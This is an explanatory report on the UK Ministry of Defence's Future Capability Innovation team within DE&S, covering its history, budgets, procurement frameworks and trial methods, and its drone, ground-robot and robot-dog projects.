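# The Future Capability Innovation team at Defence Equipment & Support

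## What was the Future Capability Innovation team, and what was it for?

Future Capability Innovation (FCI) was a team of about 100 people in the UK Ministry of Defence. It tried out drones, ground robots and other new military technology, and moved what worked towards regular purchase. The team belonged to Defence Equipment & Support (DE&S), which buys and maintains equipment for the armed forces. DE&S set it up in September 2019 as the Future Capability Group (FCG) and renamed it a little over four years later. On 1 July 2025 the team and the ministry's other innovation organisations became part of a new body, UK Defence Innovation (UKDI), as the ministry announced in *A new era for Defence Innovation*.

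### How the ministry normally buys equipment

DE&S buys everything from fighter jets and patrol boats to protective clothing, supports it in use, and later disposes of it. According to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026), DE&S had 11,777 civilian and military staff in the year to March 2026 and spent £13.257 billion on equipment and support across 666 live projects. It ran most of its work from Abbey Wood in Bristol.

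While FCI existed, though, DE&S did not own the equipment budget. The ministry gave most of that money to the front line commands: the Royal Navy, the British Army, the Royal Air Force and a joint headquarters then called UK Strategic Command. Each command decided what it needed most, then agreed a plan with DE&S that listed what DE&S would buy for it, at what cost and by when.

A conventional purchase goes through six stages, which the ministry shortens to CADMID: concept, assessment, demonstration, manufacture, in-service and disposal. The command and DE&S first work out what the forces need, then compare ways of meeting that need and their costs. In demonstration, a contractor develops the chosen design and proves that it works. Officials have to approve a business case before the ministry commits most of the money. A purchase with formal approval and funding for many years ahead is called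 a "programme of record".

This can take many years. According to the October issue of DE&S's magazine, *Desider* (2024), DE&S gave BAE Systems an £870 million contract for a new Typhoon radar in 2022, a prototype first flew in 2024, and the radar should be ready for service towards the end of the decade. Simpler equipment takes less time, but the difference is smaller than an outsider might expect. In the March issue of *Desider* (2024), the project team for a new Army rifle presented its delivery of 1,620 rifles in under two years as fast.

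New technology fits badly into such a system. Engineers grade a technology's maturity by its technology readiness level, from 1 (someone has observed the basic principle) to 9 (the technology has been proven in use). Research laboratories do much of their work near the bottom of the scale. A programme of record needs technology much nearer the top, because the ministry is about to spend a great deal of money on it. Suppose a small company builds a drone that flies well in a trial, and the soldiers who tried it want more. The Army settled its spending plan before the drone existed, so no programme has the money to buy it in quantity, and the company may run out of cash before the next plan. People in defence call this gap between trial and purchase the valley of death. In an interview with the organisers of the London arms fair DSEI, James Gavin, the head of FCI, said, "We bridge the infamous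 valley of death" (DSEI, *Head of UK MoD's FCI outlines plans, support for industry*, 2025).

### The launch in 2019

In the October 2019 issue of *Desider* (DE&S, 2019), Graham Finch, the team's first head, gave two main reasons for creating it. A reform programme inside DE&S had found that the people in the commands who sponsor new equipment needed purchasing advice earlier. The ministry had also started several funds and schemes to bring new technology into use faster, "sometimes in areas in which DE&S has no current expertise". The chief executive, Sir Simon Bollom, therefore asked for a self-contained team at the centre of DE&S, which opened on 30 September 2019. Finch warned that the team would take time to reach its full potential.

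The group built on DE&S's existing Technology Office, which had experience of managing technology, demonstrating concepts and running experiments. That office had a technical focus, and Finch wanted the new group to give broader advice, so it got commercial, financial and programme management staff of its own. A command considering a new kind of robot, for example, needs to know whether the robot works, but also what sort of contract to use, what the robot will cost to keep, and how to get the purchase approved. Engineers alone can answer only part of that. DE&S later advertised that the commercial staff also gave the group a "direct line to market", so it could develop ideas with suppliers quickly.

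The group was to draw on specialists elsewhere in DE&S for expertise on ships, aircraft or vehicles. Finch called this a hub-and-spoke model and described the group as an "incubator" for novel concepts.

Some of the group's early work looks less like an incubator's. The same issue of *Desider* reported a £67 million contract with QinetiQ for satellite navigation receivers that resist jamming and false signals. The programme was due to run for ten years, much longer than a quick trial. Andy Hooper, a team leader in the group, credited its project managers, engineers and commercial staff. But a minister had announced the contract at DSEI earlier in September, before the group formally opened, so the work must have begun under an earlier team, most likely the Technology Office. Finch's own example, Artemis, was closer to the stated purpose. It was a project with the Royal Air Force to demonstrate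 what a satellite in low orbit could do.

### The remit

DE&S said on its web page *Future Capability Innovation (FCI)* that the team helped the armed forces make informed decisions, and that it reduced the technical and commercial risk of new concepts, requirements and solutions. It usually did so in the "pre-concept" phase, before the first stage of a conventional purchase.

Technical risk is the chance that a device fails to do what its maker promises, or does it only in good conditions. Commercial risk includes unpredictable prices and requirements that no supplier can meet. The *DE&S Future Capability Group and Futures Lab briefing*, from the trade association techUK, added problems of people and process, since a machine can work and still be too hard for its operators to use. The group dealt with these risks by buying small numbers of a product and letting soldiers or sailors try it.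 A trial that led to a rejection was still useful, at least in principle, because it is much cheaper to learn that a ground robot gets stuck after buying two than after buying two hundred.

According to the same DE&S page, the remaining part of FCI's remit was to try out working methods that the rest of DE&S could adopt. In Desider's *TOMORROW*, written while the team still had its old name, Gavin was more ambitious and spoke of methods that "dramatically speed up procurement". This mattered because a hundred people could not buy much of what the armed forces use, however quickly they worked, but their methods could spread to the thousands of other people in DE&S.

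DE&S placed the team in the middle of a chain. At one end stood the bodies that experiment:

- the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the ministry's own research laboratory;
- the Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), which paid companies and universities to develop promising ideas;
- the innovation hubs of the commands, such as the Navy's NavyX, whose first live trial in 2019 had an uncrewed boat (one with nobody aboard) send pictures to the frigate HMS Argyll.

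FCI was supposed to take technology that had come through this first round, explore it further and push it towards use. The ordinary DE&S delivery teams then took over and ran the programmes of record. Gavin said that FCI was "not a traditional MOD delivery team" of that kind. techUK told its member companies that the group was not there for science projects or for technology at low readiness levels.

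FCI could test a drone, advise on it and find a good supplier, but the commands held the equipment money. techUK noted that they also funded DE&S's new specialist centres. Even a successful trial would not lead to a bulk order unless a command decided to buy the drone and found room in its budget.

### From FCG to FCI

James Gavin had taken over from Finch by the spring of 2021. Gavin had worked in other government departments and in industry before joining DE&S, according to Navy Leaders' conference biography, *James Gavin*.

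The first visible change under Gavin was a set of "centres of expertise", each gathering scattered projects on one subject, and the people working on them, into a single group. Defence Online (2021) reported the launch of the first, the Expeditionary Robotics Centre of Expertise, on 25 May 2021. DE&S ran it jointly with the Army, from Abbey Wood and from the Army's BattleLab in Dorset, where staff could work alongside industry staff. The centre began with robotic vehicles for platoons, very small drones, robots that carry supplies to forward troops, and how soldiers and machines should work as a team. The June issue of DE&S's *Desider* (2021) called the centre a pathfinder for the organisation's new strategy. The Navy later joined as a partner.

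In September 2021, DE&S (2021) announced a second centre, for the "digital battlespace", broadly the networks and software that connect sensors, commanders and weapons. It served all the commands. The third, for high value manufacturing, followed one summer, in 2022 at the earliest. Its early work was mainly on 3D printing, which DE&S hoped would reduce long waits for spare parts and help with parts that nobody makes any more. The group offered successful bidders a share of up to £1 million for the first task. It also contributed its knowledge of robotics to the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre, a federation that helps the rest of the ministry adopt AI.

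DE&S renamed the team in the winter of 2023-24, though the exact date is not public. Fitzpatrick (2024), in *Futures Lab Provider Network engagement*, still used the old name for a meeting in November 2023, while the March 2024 *Desider* introduced Gavin as head of the Future Capability Innovation team. DSEI reported that the name changed because the team had taken in other DE&S teams that did similar work, but it did not name those teams.

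DE&S underwent a larger reorganisation in 2024. Until then it had separate domains for air, land, ships and "strategic enablers", and Gavin conceded that a command with a request had more than four possible points of entry. The new structure had four areas, of which two, the Gateway and Core, mattered to FCI. The Gateway was the single "front door", where DE&S staff met the commands and industry early and helped them decide what to ask for. Core held the delivery teams and their programmes of record. DE&S put FCI in the Gateway to test equipment and methods before passing them on to Core.

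Gavin reorganised the team at about the same time. In the October 2024 *Desider*, Gavin wrote bluntly that Western military innovation had spread its effort across too many technologies over the previous decade, which critics called "innovation tourism". Teams had explored technologies without much pressure to get any of them into use. This was partly self-criticism, because FCG had been part of that effort. Under its new remit, FCI would move away from the pre-concept projects that had been its normal business.

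Two new groups replaced the teams that had each looked after a particular command. The Prototype Warfare Team started with a need stated by front-line users and quickly developed something to meet it. The Capability Accelerator Team started with a new technology, identified its uses, and rushed it into operations if it proved useful and affordable. James Hanlon, who joined in 2024, was chief technology officer across both, according to Defence Leaders' *James Hanlon*.

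The war in Ukraine was behind much of this. Gavin had argued in March 2024 that Britain should copy how quickly Ukrainian companies changed their products after hearing from soldiers, and should accept equipment that was 80 per cent perfect if it met the minimum requirements. The ministry calls this approach spiral development, which means buying an early version, letting the users find its faults, and improving it in repeated rounds.

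### Staff and money

The best figures on the team's size come from two written answers the ministry gave to Parliament, one on spending and one on staff. Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, has both. The last column below is equipment spending divided by staff.

| Financial year | Equipment (£m) | Operating costs (£m) | Full-time equivalent staff, 31 March | Equipment per head (£m) |
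|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019-20 | 43.0 | 5.9 | 88 | 0.49 |
| 2020-21 | 30.0 | 7.6 | 97 | 0.31 |
| 2021-22 | 45.8 | 8.9 | 95 | 0.48 |
| 2022-23 | 198.3 | 11.3 | 113 | 1.76 |

The ministry also gave a figure of 46 staff for 2018-19, before the group existed. It did not explain the figure, which probably refers to the Technology Office. If so, the team nearly doubled in its first year, which fits Finch's account of adding whole professions to a technical office.

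In 2022-23 equipment spending more than quadrupled to £198 million, while staff numbers rose by 19 per cent. The ministry gave no reason. Part of the rise in spending was already planned. On 1 February 2022, Savage (2022) reported for the defence publisher Janes that the group had about £300 million to spend over three years. Spread evenly, that would be £100 million a year, roughly double what the group had been spending, but £198 million is about two thirds of the three-year total. Russia invaded Ukraine three weeks after the report, and the team later bought equipment for Ukraine, which may well account for some of the rest. The published figures do not separate those purchases.

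The higher spending per head doesn't show that the team had become more efficient either, because ordering fifty drones of a type takes little more staff time than ordering five. DE&S as a whole spent about £1.1 million per head in 2025-26, so FCG's spending per head in 2022-23 was more typical of a buyer than of a team running experiments. The published figures stop in March 2023, so they don't show whether spending stayed at that level.

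## How did it buy, test and develop new technology?

A purchase usually began when a command noticed a problem. The Army, for example, was testing robots that carry supplies to soldiers, and suspected that none would suit troops cut off on foot in a city. According to DE&S's *INNOVATIVE BY INSTINCT* (2022), an issue of *Desider*, the Future Capability Group responded by buying two kinds of robot dog. The robots arrived only two months after the gap was spotted.

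Most purchases took more steps. The team wrote down what the users needed, then advertised the work on the Defence Sourcing Portal, the ministry's website for competitions, or approached only the companies on a framework, a list of suppliers the ministry has approved in advance. It chose a few suppliers, bought small numbers of their products and gave them to a military unit to try. The suppliers changed the products in response to complaints, and the users tried them again. Eventually a DE&S delivery team took over, or the work stopped.

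A project's outcome depended heavily on money. The group managed SYNERGIA, a Royal Air Force programme against small drones, which was due to end in March 2022. By then its equipment was already supporting operations. Partly because of its good results, Air Command and the ministry's central finance and capability staff agreed to pay for three more years, so that SYNERGIA could become a programme of record to protect military sites.

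Foreign companies could also bid through the portal, but Gavin said at DSEI in 2025, without giving figures, that small and medium-sized British firms had recently won most of the team's work. Gavin said these firms replied quickly and answered the question the team had asked, while many large companies tried to adapt something they already made, which often wasted "everyone's time".

### Futures Lab

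A command with only a vague idea of what it needed could ask Futures Lab for a study before buying anything. The lab, which started in 2021 to replace an earlier scheme called Niteworks, put together a team of outside experts for each question. DE&S said the lab mainly worked before the concept stage of a purchase, though a project could use it at any point. According to techUK, the experts might go as far as demonstrating a moderately mature technology.

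The command received a road map for its project. The experts advised on how to buy, use, maintain and dispose of the equipment, and pointed out problems that might require a change of plan. The ministry owned the findings and could share them with other teams. Rachel Crease, who managed the lab, said this prevented duplicate work and purchases of kit that "ends up sat on a shelf gathering dust". QinetiQ's *Futures Lab* lists subjects including medical drones, alternative navigation and ways of producing water on expeditions.

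Universities could also take part through the lab. QinetiQ counts more than 300 organisations in the network, of which 74 per cent are small or medium-sized firms and ten are universities, although one university can supply many experts.

QinetiQ promises "impartial decision support", but it is a defence company that sells its own products and services. Futures Lab runs through DE&S's Engineering Delivery Partner contract, which is held by Aurora, a QinetiQ-led group. QinetiQ had also won the satellite navigation contract that FCG managed in 2019. QinetiQ could therefore gain by steering a command towards its own products or towards more engineering work for Aurora. The command might not notice, since it lacked the expertise to do the study itself.

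A team drawn from several organisations is harder for one company to sway, and other experts can check findings that the ministry owns. But the descriptions of the service by DE&S and QinetiQ don't mention a rule against companies bidding for work they helped to define, though the contract may contain one. Without such a rule, a command could reasonably trust the lab on whether a technology works, but should be more careful about its advice on who should supply it.

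### How the frameworks worked

When the command knew what it wanted, a framework could save time. Officials have to check the supplier and agree terms before signing an ordinary contract, but on a framework they had already done most of this.

FCI had three main frameworks in early 2025. Human Machine Teaming covered robots and drones, chiefly for the Army. The Heavy Lift Challenge covered cargo drones for the Navy. Multi-Domain Integrated Swarm covered common data standards and connections to let uncrewed systems from different makers work together.

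The ministry advertised places on its frameworks on Find a Tender, the government's website for procurement notices. *Human Machine Teaming*, a notice on the site, describes the human-machine teaming framework as one for experiments and "small-scale procurement". A company had to fill in a questionnaire to show that it was suitable, then submit a tender for a place, before it could compete for orders. The ministry divided each framework into lots by technical speciality, and called the swarm framework "particularly suitable for SMEs" (small and medium-sized enterprises) in a notice that Defence Online reprinted. But it warned applicants, in a 2022 notice on Find a Tender, that a place came with no guarantee of work.

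The frameworks' values could also mislead a new supplier, because they showed how much work could be ordered, and each order still needed funding. The ministry estimated on Find a Tender that it would buy £60 million of work through the swarm framework over four years, and Janes put Human Machine Teaming at £300 million over three. The Army gave Human Machine Teaming unusually steady support, however, with a task that ran from November 2021 to March 2025. Suzy Harris, who led the robotics centre, said the longer funding would let the team plan properly.

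On a traditional "closed" framework, the ministry runs one competition, and a company that misses it stays out until the framework ends. FCI reopened its frameworks to newcomers without making existing members reapply. Gavin said this happened every six months or so, but some waits were longer, which matters a good deal to a start-up with a few months' cash. Human Machine Teaming opened in spring 2022 and reopened in October 2022, May 2023 and April 2024, so the last wait was eleven months unless there was another round in late 2023. The ministry said on Find a Tender that it also planned to reopen the swarm framework twice a year, but the second reopening did not come until July 2023, about two years after the original competition.

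Gavin also claimed that the team could place a framework contract in days, while traditional methods often took more than a month. At least one contract took longer. BidStats' *Human Machine Teaming Framework* (2023) records a £2 million purchase of drones weighing under 4 kg from Coptrz of Leeds. Bids were due on 28 September 2022 and the contract began on 2 December, 65 days later. The two sides may have signed some time before the start date, and this was the framework's first year, so one case does not disprove the claim, but it suggests that Gavin did not count the time needed to compare the bids.

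### Buy and Try at Scale

The group had been working out this way of buying since at least March 2021, when DE&S called it Buy and Try at Scale, or BATS, in that month's issue of *Desider*. Companies signed the terms and conditions at the start. The group then held a competition, bought small numbers of the winning products and gave them to a trials unit. The unit's feedback determined the next experiment, and the group repeated the process until it understood what the armed forces should ask for.

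Suppose a platoon tries ten small drones in winter. The soldiers find that the batteries run down faster in the cold and that they cannot work the controls in gloves. They also learn that each drone needs a trained operator and spare propellers. The supplier can fix the controls for the next batch while the Army works out the training and spares. If the Army had written its requirement before the trial, it would probably have specified the drone's range and speed but not controls that work with gloves.

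BATS produced a well-tested requirement for a later purchase and, despite its name, involved little buying at scale. Brad Hayward, the group's commercial manager, said the team also needed a greater "appetite for risk" to keep up with new technology.

By March 2022 Gavin was promoting an extended version called BATSO, in which the O stood for "operationalise". It was meant to help companies produce more and find a way to sell to the armed forces. A company could improve its product in every round of BATS and satisfy the trials unit, yet still receive no order. BATSO addressed that weakness, but the commands still controlled the money.

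### 3-2-1 and the bake-off

By 2025 Gavin had described two models for running a competition. In the more traditional one, "3-2-1", the ministry funds three companies to each develop a minimum viable product, the earliest version that users can usefully try. It picks the best two and pays them to reach a minimum deployable capability, a version good enough for a first group of users to take on operations. One company then goes into production and keeps improving the product.

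In an "off the shelf bake off", the ministry skips most of that development. It buys finished equipment, normally from two companies, tests the products against each other and keeps one supplier. The companies can still improve their products during the contest.

| | 3-2-1 | Bake-off |
|---|---|---|
| Companies at each stage | Three, two, one | Two, one |
| Who pays for early development | Mostly the ministry | The company or its earlier customers |
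| Maturity at the start | Lower: the product still needs development | High: the product is already on sale |
| Main risk to the ministry | Paying for products that fail | Missing a better idea that is not ready |
| Companies it favours | Small firms with a good idea and little cash | Firms that already have a finished product |

3-2-1 is expensive by design. The ministry pays to develop three minimum viable products and two deployable products, and companies that eventually lose develop three of those five. In return, the ministry can compare ideas before anyone has finished developing them. A bake-off costs the ministry less and should be faster, but a company has to find the development money elsewhere before it can enter.

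Gavin accepted that bake-offs might involve fewer small firms, and said that 3-2-1 would remain for projects that needed less mature technology. This fits poorly with Gavin's praise for small firms, which were winning most of the team's work. If FCI had moved much of its buying to bake-offs, it would have excluded some of the suppliers it found easiest to work with.

The entry requirements can be strict. In a 2025 notice on Find a Tender for minefield-breaching vehicles that can operate without a crew, the ministry went straight to a minimum deployable capability. It would reject any bidder that could not supply six systems on time, which would rule out a two-person company with only a good prototype at the questionnaire stage.

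### The mortar competition

FCI planned to hold a bake-off for a 120 mm mortar on a light vehicle. Savage (2025) reported in *UK plans to launch new mortar competition* that the contest would open in mid-2025. Two companies would fit their mortars to a vehicle the Army already used, and the ministry would buy a batch to learn from before any larger order. Savage said FCI's Capability Acceleration Team would run the contest, with support from Aurora.

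In September 2025 the ministry published a request for information under the name Project STOKES. It wanted about 60 mortars, probably for the Jackal 3 Extenda, a light patrol vehicle. According to Stotles' *120mm Light Mounted Mortar Variant-Hinged*, the ministry would consider only hinged mortars, which travel on the vehicle and swing down over the back to fire. It expected these to be cheaper and quicker to fit than the alternatives. It hoped to invite tenders in January 2026 and hold tests that summer.

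The timetable soon slipped. Shephard Media's *British Army's Project Stokes 120mm mortar bids due in March 2026* reported that companies had until the end of March just to answer the request for information. It named the Future Capability Group as the issuer, although the team had by then changed its name and joined UKDI, so the public record leaves some doubt about who was in charge. The likely contenders were NTGS of Spain, Elbit Systems UK, and Babcock with ST Engineering of Singapore, all of which had a mortar to show. Ukrainian troops were already using the NTGS mortar, according to Overt Defense's *UK Launches Project Stokes* (2025).

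On 17 July 2026 the minister Luke Pollard told MPs that the ministry had paused STOKES until it settled questions of "prioritisation, resourcing and funding", as UK Parliament's *Weapons* (2026) records. STOKES was meant to replace the Army's 105 mm gun and 81 mm mortar, which were still due to leave service in about 2030. Army Technology reported that the government's Defence Investment Plan, published that month, did not mention the project. Nothing public suggests that the bake-off took place.

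Choosing a finished product had saved years of development, but it did not make the ministry decide any faster whether to buy it. The pause may have avoided a mistake. Army Technology estimated that a 120 mm mortar would reach no more than about 10 km, while drones in Ukraine threaten vehicles 20 to 40 km from the front. A trial with a few mortars might have shown whether a fast vehicle could fire and escape in those conditions before anyone had to commit to 60.

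### Prototype warfare

FCI's Prototype Warfare Team took its name from a wider idea about how armed forces should develop equipment. In *Prototype Warfare in the Maritime Domain*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, Kaushal and Louth (2026) define prototype warfare as deliberately giving forces early prototypes, accepting some failure and waste, and learning from how people use them. Sailors and soldiers become part of the development team. The approach works best when performance depends mostly on software, because the hardware is then cheap to replace and every trial produces data for the next version. Kaushal and Louth wrote about the Royal Navy and did not discuss FCI, but BATS and 3-2-1 follow much the same reasoning.

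They defend the waste by arguing that nobody can predict what a war will require, so a force with a wider range of equipment can adapt more easily. They also cite, as a warning, a nineteenth-century school of French naval thinkers that put its faith in torpedo boats and other new ideas and left France with what one admiral called "a fleet of experiments".

A military risks collecting prototypes without finding out which ones are worth ordering in large numbers. Peacetime tests are usually gentler than war, which exposes bad equipment quickly. Soldiers on Salisbury Plain may like a drone that Russian jamming would bring down in minutes. FCI could partly address this problem by using reports from the front, because it also bought equipment for Ukraine.

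Harsher tests are more dangerous, though. In the March 2022 *Desider*, the DE&S chief executive wrote "Safety comes first", while Gavin wanted to encourage "greater risk appetite". In the same issue, Richard Browning, who built a personal jet suit, offered a way to reconcile them. He said experiments may fail as long as nobody gets hurt, the authorities don't shut the project down, and there is money left for another attempt. A small ground robot that drives into a ditch easily meets these conditions, but a heavy cargo drone needs much more checking before it flies over a ship's crew.

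Kaushal and Louth found that exercise organisers often keep small companies' equipment away from the main exercise for safety, which removes the realistic conditions the companies came for. Officials also have reason to be cautious, because the person responsible for a programme can be personally liable for bypassing the normal process. Kaushal and Louth suggest that the institution should take on that liability for selected fast projects, and that testers should get extra pay for risk, as Navy divers do. Moving the liability would help only if the institution then examined the risk properly.

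In a sample of 50 defence purchases from several countries, Kaushal and Louth found that those with early operational testing tended to enter service sooner. They have not published the data, and they concede that they could not measure each programme's complexity well. This matters because simple equipment may be both easier to test early and quicker to finish.

They challenge 3-2-1 most directly on money, arguing that private investors will pay for early prototypes, so the ministry should offer companies access to users and test sites and save its cash for production. Their main example is Subsea Craft, which a wealthy family funded. The company also supported the research, and Louth is one of its non-executive directors. A small firm without a rich backer would still need the ministry's first payment, so the example is weak evidence for ending that payment. The case for more production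 money is stronger, because the mortar companies had brought finished weapons to the ministry and the project still stalled over whether to fund it.

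## What did its drone and robot projects produce?

Well over a hundred of the team's drones and robots reached trials, unlike the mortar. Most projects for British forces ended after the trial. Soldiers tried a small batch, the ministry published little about what they found, and no programme of record followed. The team's work for Ukraine had far more funding, but several other parts of the ministry shared that work.

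Suppliers called nearly all of these machines autonomous, which could mean different things. An operator steers a remotely controlled robot the whole time, while a robot that navigates by itself needs only a destination or a task. Some machines also use AI to recognise objects, such as a person in a video, but a drone can fly itself without this ability.

### Small drones and swarms

The Army wanted to know what a platoon could do with a drone light enough for one soldier to carry. FCG bought such drones through a "nano" drone programme, in numbered rounds called spirals. In practice, the programme covered anything under 4 kg. Shephard Media's *UK picks partner to provide small UAVs for testing* reported that, for some earlier experiments, the contractor KBR was to supply the Sky Mantis, a British quadcopter that could fly for an hour.

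Spiral 4 is the best documented round. The ministry received nine bids and gave technical quality 80 per cent of the marks. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Nano Unmanned Air Systems Experimentation Programme Spiral 4* (2022) records a £3.1 million contract with Marlborough Communications Limited (MCL), signed on 30 March 2022. A second ministry notice of the same name records a £1.9 million contract with Coptrz, signed the same day, for 100 drones, or £19,000 each. The Army's infantry trials unit at Warminster was to try them.

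MCL's drone was the X2D, made by the American company Skydio. It weighs about 1.4 kg and folds to roughly the length of a school ruler, according to Popular Science's *The UK’s wee military recon drones will double as cartographers*. Skydio (2022) said the drone came with AI and 3D scanning software and could do reconnaissance and security patrols. The AI mainly helped it fly around obstacles, and a soldier still decided where it should go and why.

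Skydio expected Spiral 4 to inform the Army's later requirements. It may well have done so, but neither the Army nor DE&S has published what the soldiers thought of either drone. Coptrz won a further £2 million order for drones in the same weight class later that year. DE&S also bought the Parrot Anafi USA, a folding reconnaissance drone that Army patrols can launch in under a minute, according to DE&S's *Parrot drone boosts Army's ISR capabilities*. That drone reached ordinary use, but no public evidence connects its purchase to FCG's trials.

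Spiral 5 tested whether one soldier could run several drones at once. FCG's engineering manager, Dominic Ferrett, told Janes (2022) that the competition took only a month. FCG bought five systems from Elbit, each with six drones, and five from Atlas Dynamics, each with four drones and a "nest" where they landed and swapped batteries. Elbit's contract was worth £2.08 million, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *CCDT/602 NANO UNMANNED AIR SYSTEMS EXPERIMENTATION PROGRAME Spiral 5* (2022). That comes to about £69,000 a drone, more than three times Coptrz's price, though Elbit's price also covered the software that ran the missions.

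The Army and FCG demonstrated both systems on Salisbury Plain on 4 August 2022 (Savage, 2022). Soldiers operated the drones rather than the manufacturers. According to the British Army, the Atlas operator controlled four drones from a tablet, though Savage counted five. The operator gave each drone its task by hand, which was closer to one person doing four jobs than to a swarm. Elbit's operator could give six drones a shared mission or separate ones, which they then flew by themselves. In one scenario, AI software also planned the flights, pointed out things of interest and had drones follow them where necessary. The Army did not publish how often the software was right.

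Ferrett said the team had "proved the concept that one person can fly six drones". The team also got approval from the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates military flying and had never before cleared a swarm with a single operator. Later projects could build on that approval, whichever drone they used. But the Army's account did not mention jamming or an opposing force, and six drones are much harder to manage when some lose contact. Ferrett hoped that one operator would eventually control forty or more, alongside ground robots.

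The Multi-Domain Integrated Swarm project dealt with incompatible networks. Each command had been developing its own, so a Navy drone might be unable to send a picture to an Army robot. FCG ran the project for the ministry's Defence Innovation Unit. Savage's *UK awards contracts for UAS swarm project* reports Gavin as saying that Sierra Nevada Corporation would link 10 to 20 Malloy drones in a series of trials. The brigadier in charge expected results within the same financial year, but the ministry has not published any, and no order for a swarm is known.

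The team's last plan for small Army drones came in the spring of 2025. Gavin told DSEI that FCI would probably hold a competition that financial year for first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers using live video from the drone's camera. FCI had been buying them for Ukraine and now wanted a version for the Army from British suppliers or foreign ones that had set up in Britain. It meant to pay one supplier to keep improving its drone, as it had done with Malloy. All this depended on the Army's plans. FCI joined UKDI a few months later, and there is no public record of the competition taking place. According to the campaign group Drone Wars UK (2025), the Army was meanwhile training soldiers to fly such drones under its own Project Lewes and looked for pilots among those who already flew its nano-drones.

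### Ground vehicles

The Remote Platoon Vehicle trials, which some suppliers called Robotic Platoon Vehicle, looked at what a small unmanned vehicle could do for about thirty soldiers on foot. It might carry their packs, bring back casualties, watch the ground ahead or fire a weapon. Fiorenza, in *UK orders seven more Mission Master A-UGVs from Rheinmetall*, and Cranny-Evans, in *MCL-IAI team awarded contract for UK’s RPV programme*, give the main orders:

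| Round | Rheinmetall | MCL |
|---|---|---|
| Spiral 1 | 4 cargo vehicles, ordered in late 2019 | 4 Mission Adaptable Platform System vehicles |
| Spiral 2 | 4 armed vehicles, ordered in February 2021 | 4 vehicles for surveillance and carrying loads, made by its partner Israel Aerospace Industries |
| Spiral 3 | 4 surveillance and 3 cargo vehicles, ordered in January 2022 | No known order |

Shephard Media's *Reamda upgrades Grasshopper UGV observation mast* reported that General Dynamics also won a contract to supply its MUTT robot. The ministry did not publish prices. Another team may have started the work, since FCG had only just opened when Rheinmetall got its first order, but FCG's *Drone Industry Action Group Update* (2022) lists the vehicles in the group's portfolio.

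Rheinmetall's Mission Master could do some of its own driving with an autonomy kit called PATH, which Mönch's *Armed Variant for Evaluation in RPV Spiral 2* describes as central to the vehicle. The company also promoted a "wolf pack" of several Mission Masters that shared information through AI while one person managed them all, according to Defence Today. It is unclear whether British soldiers ever used the vehicles this way. The Israeli vehicle weighed 1.8 tonnes fully loaded and could carry 550 kg, but Cranny-Evans gave no level of autonomy for it.

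In this project, at least some of the users' complaints led to design changes. After feedback from the first two rounds, Rheinmetall strengthened the vehicle's frame and drivetrain for Spiral 3 and improved access for maintenance. Its model also carried a diesel generator for long missions.

The Army kept using the Mission Master and took it to a large exercise in the United States, as Defence Blog's *British Army fields stealth robot in US combat drill* reported. The vehicle did not become standard equipment for platoons. In a March 2025 answer to Parliament, *Uncrewed Systems* (Eagle, 2025), the minister Maria Eagle still described five years of such trials as "concept and assessment work" and named no programme to buy the vehicles.

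The robots themselves may be part of the reason. In *Uncrewed Ground Systems*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute, the Army officer Patrick Hinton found that they moved slowly, struggled on difficult ground and took up a lot of the operator's attention. Someone also has to transport, charge and repair them, so a force with robots may need more soldiers than one without them. Hinton advised using them in rear areas and at a distance from the enemy. Supporting a platoon fighting on foot in a wood or a town was among the worst uses for them.

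The Army later gave ARX Robotics UK a contract to build ground robots in Britain, according to Forces News. Soldiers had tried the company's Gereon robot, and one officer said in Soldier's *UGVs put to the test* that it got into an observation position much faster than a human patrol would. Those trials were part of a separate scheme, Taskforce Rapstone, and FCI is not known to have been involved.

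In Project Theseus, FCG tried to automate the decision about which robot to send. A soldier at the front would ask for supplies, and the software would choose between a ground vehicle and a drone, then give the machine its task. FCG called this a first step towards Human Machine Teaming, the Army programme behind the framework. The programme was supposed to measure how much more effective robots made a brigade, in time for an investment decision in 2025, but no such measurement has been published.

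#### The heavy vehicles

In February 2023 FCG brought three much larger vehicles to the Army's armoured trials unit at Bovington in Dorset. According to a notice on Find a Tender, the ministry wanted to know how useful heavy robots would be alongside crewed armoured vehicles, by day and night, against an enemy at least as capable as Britain. The notice set the threshold for "heavy" at 3 tonnes, although the Army later put it at 5.

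Elbit brought the ROBUST, which carries a 30 mm gun in an autonomous turret. According to Breaking Defense's *Britbots* (2023), Milrem of Estonia brought the Type X, which it sells as a "wingman" for tanks, and Rheinmetall brought a crewless version of its small Wiesel armoured vehicle. It is unclear how much the vehicles drove themselves. The Army's definition of "heavy" included remotely controlled systems, according to Dunlop, and the notice asked the companies to demonstrate their control modes. The ministry listed each contract at £0, so the companies presumably covered their own costs.

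The trial lasted two weeks and covered speed, rough ground and communications. Gavin called it a success but said the work was at "the very early, tentative stages", and the commander of the trials unit talked about what might be possible in 10, 20 or 30 years. The ministry published no scores and ordered none of the three. The trial was reasonable value for its price because it showed that the Army should wait before buying.

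### Robot dogs and the Defence AI Centre

FCG bought two models of robot dog, Spot from Boston Dynamics and the V60 from Ghost Robotics. Soldiers from 23 Parachute Engineer Regiment tried the V60 with FCG's robotics centre to see whether it could scout dangerous places or carry supplies. DE&S said it moved at up to 3 metres a second, about the pace of a jogger, and could arrive by parachute or helicopter. It had cameras on every side, and an optional laser scanner could build a 3D map of the area ahead.

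DE&S described the V60 as "not an autonomous system", and an operator steered it with a control pad at all times. It could carry only 10 kg, so it looked more promising for scouting than for carrying supplies. DE&S did not publish the price or the regiment's findings, and no programme of record is known.

Spot could do more by itself if programmed. In May 2022 FCG ran a "Robot Dog Olympics" at Abbey Wood, where almost 40 coders programmed the dogs to sprint 50 metres, perform a gymnastics routine and solve problems, according to DE&S (2022). The event showed visitors what the machine could do, but the gymnastics had no battlefield use.

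A second event, on robot dogs for bomb disposal, had a clearer military use. The Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre and FCG's robotics centre announced it in the UK Ministry of Defence's *DAIC’s Robot Dog Hackathon* (2023) and held it at the BattleLab in Dorset on 7-9 November 2023. Forty programmers in five teams spent two days preparing the dogs, then demonstrated them to Army specialists. In DE&S's *Can robot dogs programmed with AI find hidden explosive devices?*, Wing Commander Paul Austin of the Future Capability Innovation team praised the event, and the senior bomb disposal officer there said it would help research. DE&S did not report how many devices the dogs found or missed.

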